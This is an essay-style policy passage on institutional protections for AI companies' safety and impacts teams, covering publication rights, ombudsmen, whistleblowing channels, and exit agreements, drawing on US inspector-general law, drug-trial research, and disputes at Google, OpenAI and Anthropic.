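A safety team that can see every record may still be unable to tell anyone outside the company what it found. A right to publish without management's approval would solve this. It would also help protect the team's other rights, because outsiders can notice a suspicious dismissal or budget cut only if they know what the team was working on. When President Trump dismissed Paul Martin of the US Agency for International Development, reporters could connect the dismissal to a warning Martin's office had published a day earlier. If the warning had still been a draft, his dismissal would have looked to them like the many others.

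Regular publication also makes budget cuts easier to notice. Suppose a company's impacts team publishes a study of heavy chatbot users every spring. If managers halve the team's budget and no study appears the next year, people who relied on the last one will ask why.

In 2022 Congress required something similar for dismissals. An amendment printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* requires whoever takes over from a removed inspector general to send Congress a list of what the office was working on within 15 days, including the type of offence alleged in each investigation and the subject of each audit. The same deadline applies when an inspector general is put on leave. An AI company could easily copy this rule by requiring an acting head of safety to send the board a list of open studies within 15 days.

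### What inspectors general must publish

An inspector general's half-yearly report, which the agency head must pass to Congress unchanged, can take about four months to reach the public. For the half-year that ends on September 30, the inspector general has until October 31 to finish the report. The agency head then has 30 days to send it to Congress and another 60 days to publish it.

Individual audits appear much faster than half-yearly reports. An inspector general must post an audit online within three days of giving the final version to the agency head, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a late half-yearly report doesn't usually hide the audits themselves. It does hold back the information that outsiders most need to judge the office's independence, because in that report the inspector general must describe any attempt by the agency to interfere with the office and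 any completed audit that the public has not seen.

The U.S. Code also limits the reasons for secrecy. The reporting rules do not authorise publication of information that another law protects, that an executive order keeps secret for national security or foreign affairs, or that is part of an ongoing criminal investigation. Embarrassment to the agency is not a listed reason, and even the listed reasons generally do not allow anyone to withhold information from Congress.

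The seven-day limit for passing on reports of particularly serious problems would be too long at an AI company with a launch in ten days. The company's board should receive such a finding on the same day as the chief executive.

### How agencies can delay a report

The half-yearly reports from cabinet departments for April to September 2025 took an average of 106 days to reach the public, according to the Partnership for Public Service. The average for 2020 to 2024 was 53 days. The 43-day government shutdown that autumn fell in the weeks when offices normally prepare these reports, so it could explain most of the difference. Delays returned to normal in the next period, which supports that explanation.

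Some offices were still slow. The Department of Homeland Security's report took nine months, about five months longer than the law allows. Its inspector general blamed shutdowns, including one that affected only that department. The department's next report had not appeared by mid-August 2026, about two weeks after its deadline.

The average of 106 days was within the legal maximum, so agencies as a group could take twice as long as usual without breaking the rule. An AI company that copied these deadlines might publish a study of one model after releasing the next. The Partnership could not tell whether the inspectors general finished late or the agency heads held the reports back. A company can avoid this uncertainty by recording the dates each person receives a paper and passes it on.

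Agencies can also take a report down after publishing it. A 2021 report on support for gender equality disappeared from the website of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction in spring 2025, during a government-wide purge of diversity material. A safety team should deposit its papers with an outside archive when it publishes them.

### The Social Security phone audit

In July 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Social Security Administration's inspector general to audit how long people waited on the agency's phone line. The agency preferred to use its "average speed of answer", which had fallen to 7 minutes by September. This measure counts anyone who immediately accepts a callback as having waited zero minutes.

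The inspector general's office had planned to report another figure, the total time callers took to reach an employee. The Washington Post saw an unpublished draft in which this averaged between 46 minutes and more than two hours in 2025. The draft's revision history showed that someone deleted the figure after the agency reviewed it, the newspaper reported in *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence*. Neither the agency nor the inspector general's office answered the newspaper's questions about this.

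The published audit, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), concluded that the agency's figures were accurate and its service had improved. But it also reported that in September, callers who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited about an hour.

Reporters used these details to challenge the agency's account. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) said that, over the whole year, callers waited an average of 59 minutes on hold or one hour and 51 minutes for a callback. About 9.3 million callers waited on hold and 23.8 million waited for a callback, so the average across both groups was roughly 96 minutes. Counting every callback as a zero-minute wait reduces that average to about 17 minutes, close to the 15.9 minutes the agency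 reported for the year.

Few readers would do this calculation. The Social Security Administration (2025) announced in a press release that the audit had confirmed its figures and that the "average wait time" had fallen from 30 minutes to 7. That claim would have been much harder to make if the audit had included the total waiting time.

The agency may have had a reasonable objection to the deleted figure. People waiting for a callback can cook dinner or go to work, so an hour's wait for a callback is less of a burden than an hour on hold. Auditors also have good reason to show drafts to agencies, because the people who run a programme can spot mistakes. But the agency could have objected in the comments that agencies add to audits, where readers could have judged the objection. The revision history does not show who asked for the deletion or why, so it does not prove that the agency ordered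 it.

The rule against editing reports did not help here because it applies only to finished reports, and the deletion happened in a draft. A company's publication rule has to cover drafts too. The team should keep the version it first submitted, and anyone who wants a change should ask for it in writing.

### Sponsors' control over drug trials

Drug companies often pay university doctors to test their products, then want a say in what the doctors publish. In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) examined the plans for 647 trials with industry involvement, which ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 plans that mentioned an agreement about publication, 393 let the company reject papers or at least review them before publication, and only 39 left the researchers free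 to publish.

Readers of the resulting papers seldom learned about these agreements. Kasenda and colleagues could check the agreements for 268 published trials, and 197 of the papers did not mention the agreement. Another 25 papers suggested that the researchers had been free to publish, but the trial plans for 18 of those contained a restriction.

The figure of 393 combines the power to read and comment on a paper, which may improve it, with the power to reject it, which lets a company control what the public learns. Kasenda and colleagues could not separate the two because many plans were worded too vaguely, and they did not ask the researchers whether companies had used their powers.

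A later study distinguishes the companies' powers more clearly but covers far fewer trials. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021) examines documents from 42 trials that Danish committees approved in 2012 and 2013. The company restricted publication in some way in 30 of them. It could delay a paper in 21 trials, and in 13 the researchers had to comply with its comments. Patients were not told about the restrictions in the consent documents for any of the 30 trials. Restrictions appeared in 29 of the 32 trials that companies fully sponsored, but in only one of the ten they partly sponsored.

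Some evidence suggests that scientists delay unwelcome results. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* cites a survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists, 20% of whom had delayed a publication by over six months. Of those, 28% did so to slow the spread of undesired results, or about 6% of everyone surveyed. That 6% includes scientists who chose to delay their own papers as well as those whose sponsors made them wait.

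Most American and Canadian research universities now let sponsors delay publication only briefly, usually for less than six months, to remove their confidential information and prepare patent applications. This is a good model for AI companies because it protects real secrets without letting the sponsor judge the conclusions.

The strength of a right to publish depends heavily on its wording. *Efficacy and safety of Lenzumestrocel (Neuronata-R® inj.)*, the plan for a trial of a treatment for a fatal nerve disease, forbids researchers to publish any part of the results "unless otherwise agreed in writing by the sponsor". *UV light-mediated corneal crosslinking as (lymph)angioregressive pretreatment to promote graft survival*, an eye surgery trial, also requires the sponsor's approval, but the sponsor promises not to withhold publication for non-scientific reasons. The second clause is better,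 though someone other than the sponsor needs to decide which reasons are scientific.

A right to publish can also fail because nobody has time to write the paper. *Barriers to publishing early phase clinical trials* (Lucassen, Bergmann and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 researchers who run early cancer trials. Some described companies that dropped a drug and moved the staff to other projects, which left nobody to publish the results. One said that promises to publish were usually in the contract but were "never, ever upheld". The interviewers had recruited people by suggesting that results were going unpublished, so these views may not be typical. Still, an AI company could easily do the same by moving safety researchers to other projects soon after they finish an awkward study.

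### Disputes at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-known publication dispute at an AI company involved Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and the biases they absorb from their training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She asked who had reviewed it and what they had said, and wrote that if Google did not tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says the company fired her.

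Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and that the authors had submitted it for review one day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks. If so, Google had a fair complaint about the timing. But the company had no published list of reasons for blocking a paper, and Gebru could not appeal to anyone outside management. The paper came out in 2021, and the dispute probably made it far more famous.

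Google DeepMind later tightened its own review. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report, based on seven current and former scientists, that the company had added stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several people that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who could not imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

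A six-month wait is defensible for a paper that explains how to build a better model, since competitors could copy the method the next day. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that former researchers also said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Poor test scores are not trade secrets, but a company that uses the same review for both kinds of paper can easily claim strategic reasons for withholding embarrassing results.

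DeepMind has also faced complaints about late safety reports, including an August 2025 letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused it of breaking its safety commitments over a delayed report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, published the letter.

The dispute at OpenAI concerned its economic research team, which studies AI's impacts. According to Wired, at least two members left in 2025 partly because the company was reluctant to publish on AI's economic harms, including Tom Cunningham, who complained that the team had become an advocacy arm.

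OpenAI's 2026 report *The AI jobs transition framework* partly supports the company's reply that it had only widened the team's scope. OpenAI's economists estimated that 18% of jobs face a high near-term risk from AI, according to National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*, so the company is evidently willing to publish some bad news about the technology it sells. But the report also promotes OpenAI's own policy ideas and presents the release of more advanced models as part of the response. This fits both the company's view that it should offer solutions along with problems and Cunningham's complaint. Outsiders could judge better if they knew how many papers the economists had proposed since 2025 and how many OpenAI had stopped.

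Anthropic's societal impacts team says it has much more freedom to publish. Its head, Deep Ganguli, told The Verge, "We are going to tell the truth," and said the public deserved to hear it. The team shares its findings with the company's leaders and the public. Anthropic's research site lists 25 posts under the team's name.

The Verge's *Anthropic’s quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure* reports that the team had only nine members in a company of more than 2,000, and questions whether the team can stay independent as the company grows. Ganguli's account is good evidence that Anthropic's current leaders tolerate the work. But it describes independence in practice, which a new chief executive could end without breaking any published rule. A list of 25 posts also doesn't show whether the company stopped others from being published.

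### Good reasons to withhold a paper

Some safety research is dangerous to publish. A paper showing that a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon might include the questions that got the model to help. Security flaws, trade secrets and private conversations also justify some limits on publication, just as they justify some limits on access to records.

In most of these cases the company can remove the dangerous or private part and publish the rest. For example, it can report that its model provided weapon instructions without including the instructions. Security researchers commonly wait about 90 days after telling a company about a flaw before they describe it in public, which gives the company time to fix it and a reason to do so quickly.

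Managers may also believe, sometimes correctly, that a paper is wrong. A bad study with a company's name on it can mislead people for years. But a manager whose product the paper criticises is a poor judge of its quality. The head of safety should have two researchers from outside the team check each paper, and the company should be free to publish a reply alongside the paper.

A harder objection is that publishing puts honest companies at a disadvantage. If one company reports that its chatbot makes heavy users lonelier and its competitors don't study the question, journalists will write about the honest one. Its managers may then block similar studies, and a right to publish doesn't help a team that has no results. No publication rule can fully solve this problem, but the company can make it harder to abandon studies quietly by having the team register each study's question with the board's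 safety committee before collecting data.

### A rule for publication

The rule should begin with a closed list of grounds, so that a reason that is not on the list does not count.

| Ground | What the company may ask for | Longest delay for that part |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technical detail | Removal of the detail, but not of the finding | No limit, with a yearly review |
| Unfixed security flaw | A delay in describing the flaw | 90 days |
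| Trade secret | Removal of the secret, or time to apply for a patent | No limit for the secret; 60 days for a patent |
| Personal data | Removal or disguise of identifying details | Until the team has made the change |

A fifth ground, that a law forbids publication, is probably unavoidable. The company should have to name the law and the sentence that would break it, because otherwise lawyers can apply this ground to almost anything. Bad timing, the risk of a lawsuit, disagreement with the method and damage to the company's reputation should not count as grounds.

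The company should have 14 days to object. Each objection should identify a passage, name a ground and propose the smallest change that would solve the problem. If nobody objects in time, the team may publish, unless the head of safety or the head of security has marked the paper as possibly dangerous. In that case the paper should go to an arbiter, because a reviewer may have been away, and instructions for a weapon can't be taken back once published.

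The arbiter should settle any disagreement within seven days. The arbiter should be someone outside management who owns no shares in the company, can keep secrets and understands the research, perhaps a former editor of a security journal. The board's safety committee could appoint the arbiter for a single three-year term at a fixed fee. An arbiter who is unsure whether a passage is dangerous should be able to delay it for another 30 days and consult a specialist. This favours caution because publishing a dangerous passage is harder to correct than delaying a safe one.

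Twice a year, the company should publish the number of papers its safety and impacts teams submitted and how many of them were changed, delayed or withheld, with the reason for each decision and the length of each delay in days. It should also count registered studies that ended without a paper. For example, a report might list 12 papers submitted, eight published unchanged, three published with changes, one delayed by 90 days, none withheld, and two studies abandoned. Each paper should include a short note on what the company asked the team to change. Most of the drug trial papers lacked such a note.

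The rule also needs to protect researchers' time to write. Managers should not be able to move researchers off a registered study until the paper is submitted or the head of safety agrees in writing to end the study.

### One paper, day by day

Suppose the impacts team follows 3,000 volunteers for eight weeks. Loneliness rises by 12% among the tenth who use the company's chatbot most but does not change among the rest. The team submits its paper 30 days before the company launches a new version.

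| Day | What happens | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team submits the paper and sends the arbiter a copy | The 14-day review begins |
| 4 | The privacy office objects to a quoted conversation, because the user's job and town identify her | The team disguises both the same day |
| 8 | The product group wants the 12% figure out, because something else may have made heavy users lonelier | This is not a ground for removal, but the team adds a paragraph on other explanations |
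| 12 | The finance department objects that the main table reveals how many people use the chatbot each day | The team offers to give percentages only; finance wants the whole table out |
| 14 | The review ends | The dispute over the table goes to the arbiter |
| 16 | The communications department asks the team to wait until after the launch | The request is late, and bad timing is not a ground |
| 21 | The arbiter decides | The user numbers come out; the percentages and the 12% figure stay |
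| 26 | The company finishes its reply | The team may not edit it |
| 28 | The team publishes the paper, the reply and a list of the requested changes | The half-yearly count records one paper published with changes |

The product group's objection improved the paper, because the study did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot. Without the rule, the group could have used the same objection to get the main result removed. The finance department also had a legitimate secret, but protecting it did not require removing the whole table.

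Publishing a critical study two days before a launch would help people decide whether to use the new version. The communications department would understandably worry about the headlines, but the company could have reduced the problem by preparing its reply earlier or by adding a reminder to take breaks.

A hostile manager could still try to overwhelm the team by sending 40 objections on the thirteenth day. The arbiter should not have to wait for the team's answer before rejecting objections that name no passage or ground. If the half-yearly count also includes rejected objections, the board will soon see which department sends most of them.

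## Ombudsmen and confidential reporting channels

Ombudsmen and confidential hotlines are meant for employees with concerns they cannot prove and don't want their managers to know about. A researcher might suspect, for example, that somebody left two failed tests out of a launch report. A right to publish does little for her, because it helps teams that have finished a paper. Ombudsmen and hotlines cost little and take no power away from managers, which is probably why companies accept them more readily than a protected budget.

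### Three kinds of ombudsman

A public ombudsman investigates government on behalf of citizens. Sweden created the post in 1809, and many countries have copied it. Someone who thinks a benefits office has wrongly refused a claim can complain to the ombudsman, who reads the file, questions the officials and publishes a report. The report may recommend an apology or a payment, but the office can usually refuse.

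An organisational ombudsman works for an employer and advises its staff in confidence. GAO's *The Role of the Ombudsmen in Dispute Resolution* (2001) describes this work as an informal alternative to an agency's official procedures. The ombudsman can explain an employee's options, pass on a concern without naming the employee, or help two people settle a dispute. By professional custom, organisational ombudsmen don't conduct formal investigations or keep records that identify visitors, and telling one about a concern doesn't count as officially notifying the organisation.

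A news ombudsman handles audience complaints about a newspaper or broadcaster and criticises its journalism in public. The ombudsman can question reporters and editors and publish a verdict, but cannot make an editor issue a correction.

Even ombudsmen of the same kind have different powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Complaint-Handling, Ombudsman, and Advocacy Offices* compares federal offices that deal with the public and finds that they differ in their powers, duties and resources, and in who controls them. If an AI company announces that it has an ombudsman, its staff still need to know what information the ombudsman may see and whom the ombudsman may tell.

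### How an office that cannot give orders gets results

An ombudsman relies on access to records, confidentiality, and the threat of publishing a report that managers would rather keep private. Suppose the worried researcher tells her company's ombudsman about the two failed tests. If he can open the test database, he can read every result from that month, find the failures, and ask the product manager about the launch report without mentioning a complaint. Otherwise, he must ask the manager for those two results, and the manager can work out which of three researchers talked. The other two will then probably keep their own worries to themselves.

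Few people complain without confidentiality, so the ombudsman doesn't know which of several thousand records to open and has little to report. If the ombudsman doesn't report to the public or the board, a manager can keep promising to answer an awkward question for months, because ignoring the ombudsman has no consequences. An office can also keep all its legal rights but lack the staff to use them, as happened to the ombudsman for immigration detention before the Department of Homeland Security closed the office.

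Confidentiality is hard to keep in a small team. An organisational ombudsman can normally report only patterns to the board, such as nine people from four departments complaining that launch dates cut testing short. If the complaints all come from a safety team of eleven, the description alone may identify who made them.

Organisational ombudsmen usually make an exception to confidentiality when they see an imminent risk of serious harm. This rarely matters at most employers, but at an AI company the exception could apply to the most serious safety concerns. The company should define it in advance, so that a researcher who believes a model is dangerous knows before speaking to the ombudsman whether the ombudsman will have to disclose the concern.

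### What is known about their effectiveness

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements in how other agencies work, commissioned a study of federal ombudsmen. The study, *A Reappraisal* (Houk, Rowe and colleagues, 2016), combined a literature review with surveys, interviews, case studies and profiles of individual offices. In December 2016 the conference reported "ample evidence of benefits to agencies and the public" and urged Congress and the president to create and fund more ombudsman offices (*ACUS Finalizes Recommendation on Use of Ombuds in Federal Agencies*, 2016).

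That conclusion is stronger than the method supports. Houk and colleagues compared ombudsman offices with one another to find common and promising practices, but did not compare agencies that had an ombudsman with similar agencies that had none. The evidence of benefits therefore comes largely from people who run, use or supervise the offices. One of the researchers, Mary Rowe, had been an ombudsman at MIT for about four decades, so she knew the job unusually well but also had good reason to believe in it. According to the magazine ACResolution, a public affairs forum had recommended ombudsmen for federal bodies as early as 1967, yet almost fifty years later one aim of the study was still to develop a framework for comparing them.

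The evidence on organisational ombudsmen is mostly user satisfaction and self-report. Visitors may be satisfied because somebody listened, even if the problem continued, and a survey of visitors misses everyone who was too frightened to come.

Public ombudsmen can count how often officials do what they recommend. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman reports that councils comply with more than 99% of its recommendations. The European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, reported yearly compliance rates of roughly 75% to 90% in the 2010s. These figures are impressive for offices that mostly cannot force anyone to act, but a £200 refund counts the same as a change in national policy. An ombudsman can also raise the rate by recommending only what officials are likely to accept.

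An ombudsman's recommendations are harder to enforce when they are expensive. In March 2024 Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman found that the government had failed to give women born in the 1950s proper notice of a rise in their pension age, and recommended compensation that would have cost between £3.5 billion and £10.5 billion. The ombudsman expected the government to refuse, so it took the case to Parliament. In December 2024 the government apologised but declined to pay. A safety finding that delays a major launch is closer to this case than to a £200 refund, because acting on it is expensive.

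Comparisons of places with and without an ombudsman are rare. One comes from American nursing homes, where volunteer ombudsmen visit some homes more than others. Nelson, Huber and Walter reported in 1995 that Oregon homes with a volunteer had more reports of abuse and more action by regulators. The volunteers probably uncovered problems, although the programme may also have sent them to the worst homes. Under either explanation, residents may not have become safer.

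A 2020 George Washington University study of company hotlines covered nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, according to *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. But the study compared heavy use of reporting systems with light use, and companies whose staff trust their managers may both receive more reports and break fewer laws.

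AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells reporting software. A third of the companies that had lost money through misconduct said they had uncovered over 80% of the damage through their reporting channels. Those are the companies' own estimates, and they can't include misconduct that nobody discovered.

### News ombudsmen in Washington and New York

News ombudsmen are the closest comparison for an impacts team, because their employer pays them to publish criticism of its products. The Washington Post appointed one in 1970. It hired its ombudsmen for fixed terms and did not let editors control what they wrote. When Patrick Pexton's two-year term ended in early 2013, the Post replaced the position with a "reader representative" whose job was to answer complaints and who had much less independence.

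The New York Times created the post of public editor in 2003, after one of its reporters, Jayson Blair, had invented and copied parts of his stories. It abolished the post in 2017, about a year before the term of the last public editor, Liz Spayd, was due to end. The publisher, Arthur Sulzberger Jr., argued that readers on social media had become a more vigilant watchdog than one person could be. Readers can spot errors, but unlike a public editor, they can't question editors inside the newsroom about why a story ran.

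The ombudsman position lasted 43 years in Washington and 14 in New York, so an unprotected position for a critic can last a long time while the owners find it useful. Both newspapers were under financial pressure and readers' habits had changed, so they may have ended the position for reasons other than resentment. But no rule required either newspaper to show that its reasons were unrelated to the criticism.

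The Post's case also shows that protecting the ombudsman does not protect the position. The paper let Pexton finish his term and then left the job empty. An AI company could do the same with a head of safety on a five-year contract, so it should also have a duty to fill the position within a set time.

The Guardian's readers' editor has had stronger protection since 1997, because only the trust that owns the newspaper can dismiss the editor. The post still existed in 2025. This is only one newspaper, though, and an owner without shareholders to pay may tolerate criticism more readily anyway.

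### OpenAI's two procedures

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. It did so after a row over exit agreements under which departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. That history led Transformer to question, in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, how much of the policy was public relations. OpenAI has since improved the policy with its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, which runs to 13 pages instead of three and sets out separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns.

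| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, harassment, leaks, deliberate breaches of safety policy | Unsafe model behaviour, gaps in testing or launch procedures |
| First reply | Aim of two business days | No stated deadline |
| What OpenAI does | An investigator gathers documents and interviews people | The Compliance team and experts check whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
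| Board committee that may hear of it | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |
| How it ends | The investigator agrees the outcome with a manager; the reporter normally gets an update within 30 days | Compliance informs the reporter that the review is over |

Staff can use either procedure anonymously through the Integrity Line, a 24-hour hotline that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. The Compliance team manages the line and can exchange messages with people without learning who they are. A safety concern is defined as any risk of harm to customers, other people or society, which is broad enough to cover the concerns of an impacts team.

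When OpenAI reviews a safety concern, the reviewers mainly check how the company is making the decision, and OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. The reviewers may conclude that the concern is a business matter that already involves the right people. This is partly sensible, because a compliance officer is in no position to overrule researchers on whether a model is deceptive. But if the right people have the facts and choose to launch anyway, the review can end there. A concern reaches the Safety and Security Committee only if the reviewers think it should.

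The line between the two procedures is also unclear. Suppose someone skipped a test that OpenAI's safety policy requires. Skipping it deliberately counts as misconduct and may lead to an investigation, while an oversight is probably only a safety concern. An investigation might be the only way to find out which it was.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the earlier version and judged that the new one at least partly addressed eight of them, though OpenAI said it was already revising the policy. AIWI still could not tell how independent Compliance is of the legal department, HR and executives. It also found no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders, no way to appeal, and no way for employees to take concerns directly to the board's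 safety committee.

In September 2026 OpenAI added a procedure for incidents in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* explains how the company will track, investigate and disclose these incidents. OpenAI also published six of them from the previous six months at the same time. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the change as a new process for reporting safety issues internally. The process should make it easier for engineers to report a strange result, because they can log an incident without accusing anyone. It is less suited to a complaint that a manager ignored the result.

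### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists three channels for staff to raise safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a forum for suggesting improvements, and the anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic published its rules for the anonymous channel in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that reports still went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan. Kaplan would understand a technical report better than most compliance officers would, but he co-founded the company and helped build its models. Complaints about that officer went to the president, Daniela Amodei. She sits on the board, but she is not independent of management, since she is an executive and the chief executive is her brother.

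The published rules don't cover other misconduct, which Anthropic handles under policies it had not released. But Anthropic has promised to use monitoring and internal and external reviews to check whether people follow the rules. AIWI knew of no other leading AI company that had publicly promised this. The rules also seem to let outside research partners use the channel, which could help an evaluator who sees something wrong while working in Anthropic's offices.

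Much less is known about Google DeepMind. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of a safety ranking by a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, found that it had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025. In January 2026, AIWI listed DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had yet to publish one. Outsiders therefore can't tell who receives a DeepMind researcher's report or whether it could reach Alphabet's board. A Dutch comparison of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems, which AIWI cites, placed Google in the bottom three but was not specifically about DeepMind.

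### What the campaign for published policies found missing

In July 2025, AIWI began asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, with the support of more than 35 signatories. The Information reports that an unnamed company answered with a cease-and-desist letter. Others have been slow but not hostile. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had an unpublished policy, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer.

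The campaign's larger complaint is that no leading AI company publishes the figures needed to show whether it handles reports as its policy says it should. AIWI wants companies to disclose how many reports they receive and resolve, how many people complain of retaliation, and what share of those who made reports later left. Publishing statistics on whistleblowing cases is not unusual. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch firms, 54% did so.

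If a company with 4,000 employees receives two reports through its confidential channel in a year, it may have few problems, or staff may not trust the channel. An anonymous survey could help distinguish these explanations by asking staff whether they know about the channel and would use it.

AIWI's interviews suggest that many employees wouldn't use internal reporting channels. A large share of the current and former AI company staff it spoke to did not know about their employer's reporting system or did not understand it. One expected reporting a concern to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former employee said that managers automatically learned who had attended training on whistleblowing, which would deter the people who needed it. AIWI gives no numbers, and people who talk to a whistleblower group are probably more distrustful than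 their colleagues. Companies could easily fix the training problem by making everyone attend.

The fear of retaliation has some basis. AIWI reports that about 75% of successful whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had first raised their concerns inside their company. People who first reported internally account for 95% of the retaliation cases the commission documented. If 75% of all whistleblowers reported internally first, those who did would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not.

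That estimate is rough because the two percentages describe different groups. Much of the difference may also arise because an employer can't punish someone it doesn't know has complained. This is a good argument for anonymous channels but a weaker one for avoiding internal channels altogether, since a manager could fix a faulty test the same afternoon, while a regulator may take months to act.

A company could close most of the gaps in these policies with a few inexpensive changes. It could send every safety report to management and, at the same time, to someone who works only for the board's safety committee. It could also let anyone who disagrees with the outcome appeal to that committee, and publish the yearly figures. Managers could then no longer decide alone which concerns the directors hear about, though the employee would still not have a veto.

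### Which problems a channel suits

A confidential channel works best for one person with a specific concern that others can verify. For example, an engineer who sees a colleague change the date on a test result can report it anonymously, and an investigator can find the file without knowing who sent the tip. An organisational ombudsman is more useful when the employee is unsure what to do. A new researcher who thinks her manager is discouraging her from writing down bad results may only want to know whether this is normal and what her options are.

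Sometimes an employee needs a record more than secrecy. In Jasmine Wang's dispute with OpenAI over an executive's email, a dated report to Compliance would have supported her account better than a talk with an ombudsman who keeps no notes.

Anonymity is useless to a safety team whose work is unwelcome, because everyone knows who wrote its report. If managers cut the team's share of chips and it complained to OpenAI's Compliance team, the reviewers could find, perhaps correctly, that the right executives had made the decision with the right information.

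OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes reducing someone's responsibilities or isolating them for raising a concern. It is less clear whether a researcher who reports a bad test result as part of her normal work has "raised a concern", especially since OpenAI encourages staff to discuss safety through ordinary channels first. OpenAI also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from the definition, which gives a hostile manager an obvious defence.

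Three researchers dismissed by OpenAI alleged in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety or working with outsiders. If so, a hotline could not have protected them, because their views were already known. The departments that handle reports could also have discouraged them from reporting. OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure, improper system access and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct, and both Compliance and Security can investigate it. A researcher suspected of any of these might have to complain about the investigation to the people conducting it.

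An ombudsman from outside the company, appointed by the board's safety committee, would give such a researcher someone else to talk to, but could only recommend that the company reconsider. Managers may also argue that the safety team doesn't need its own access to the board because anyone with a concern can call the hotline. That would leave the team without a direct reporting line for its findings.

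## Law and contract: who can enforce the protections

An ombudsman can only recommend that a company reinstate a researcher it has dismissed. A court can order the company to reinstate or pay her, but only if the company broke a law or a promise that she or somebody else has the right to enforce. Most of the protections AI companies have announced don't give their researchers the right to enforce them.

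### Six kinds of promise

A promise's legal force depends on who can change it and who can sue to enforce it. The table lists kinds of promises roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of promise | Who can change it | Who can sue | AI example | What happens if the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The company, at any time | Usually nobody, unless it misled customers or investors | OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its computing power | Bad publicity and resignations |
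| Internal policy | Management | Rarely anyone, though a court may treat a policy as part of the employment contract | OpenAI's policy on raising concerns | An internal complaint, which the company itself judges |
| Employment contract | The company and the employee together | Either of them | OpenAI's exit agreements | Usually a payment of damages |
| Company charter | Directors and shareholders | Shareholders, sometimes only large ones | The special shares that let Anthropic's trust elect directors | The trustees could ask a court to seat the directors they chose |
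| Agreement with a regulator | Both sides together | The regulator | OpenAI's restructuring terms | The regulator can negotiate or go to court |
| Statute | The legislature | Whoever the statute names | California's SB 53 | Fines, and a lawsuit by the employee if the company retaliated |

A company cannot easily change its agreement with an attorney general, but a dismissed researcher cannot enforce that agreement. She can enforce her employment contract, though the company may press her to accept weaker terms when it next offers her a promotion. A head of safety should therefore want both a strong contract and a law or agreement that will still apply to her successor. No leading AI company appears to have published a contract that protects its head of safety, so the table instead shows a contract that worked against employees.

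### How exit agreements silenced OpenAI's critics

When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned as a researcher at OpenAI in April 2024, he had nearly $2 million in vested (already earned) shares, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI asked him to sign exit papers that would have barred him from criticising the company for life. He refused, although he said in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* that it was clear he would lose the shares in 60 days if he didn't sign. By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner just before shares worth close to $1 million would have vested, and offered him the shares if he signed, but he also refused.

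The agreement could keep former employees quiet without the company suing anyone, because few people will risk $2 million to criticise a former employer. Outsiders could not tell whether a departed researcher was silent because of the agreement or because they had nothing to say.

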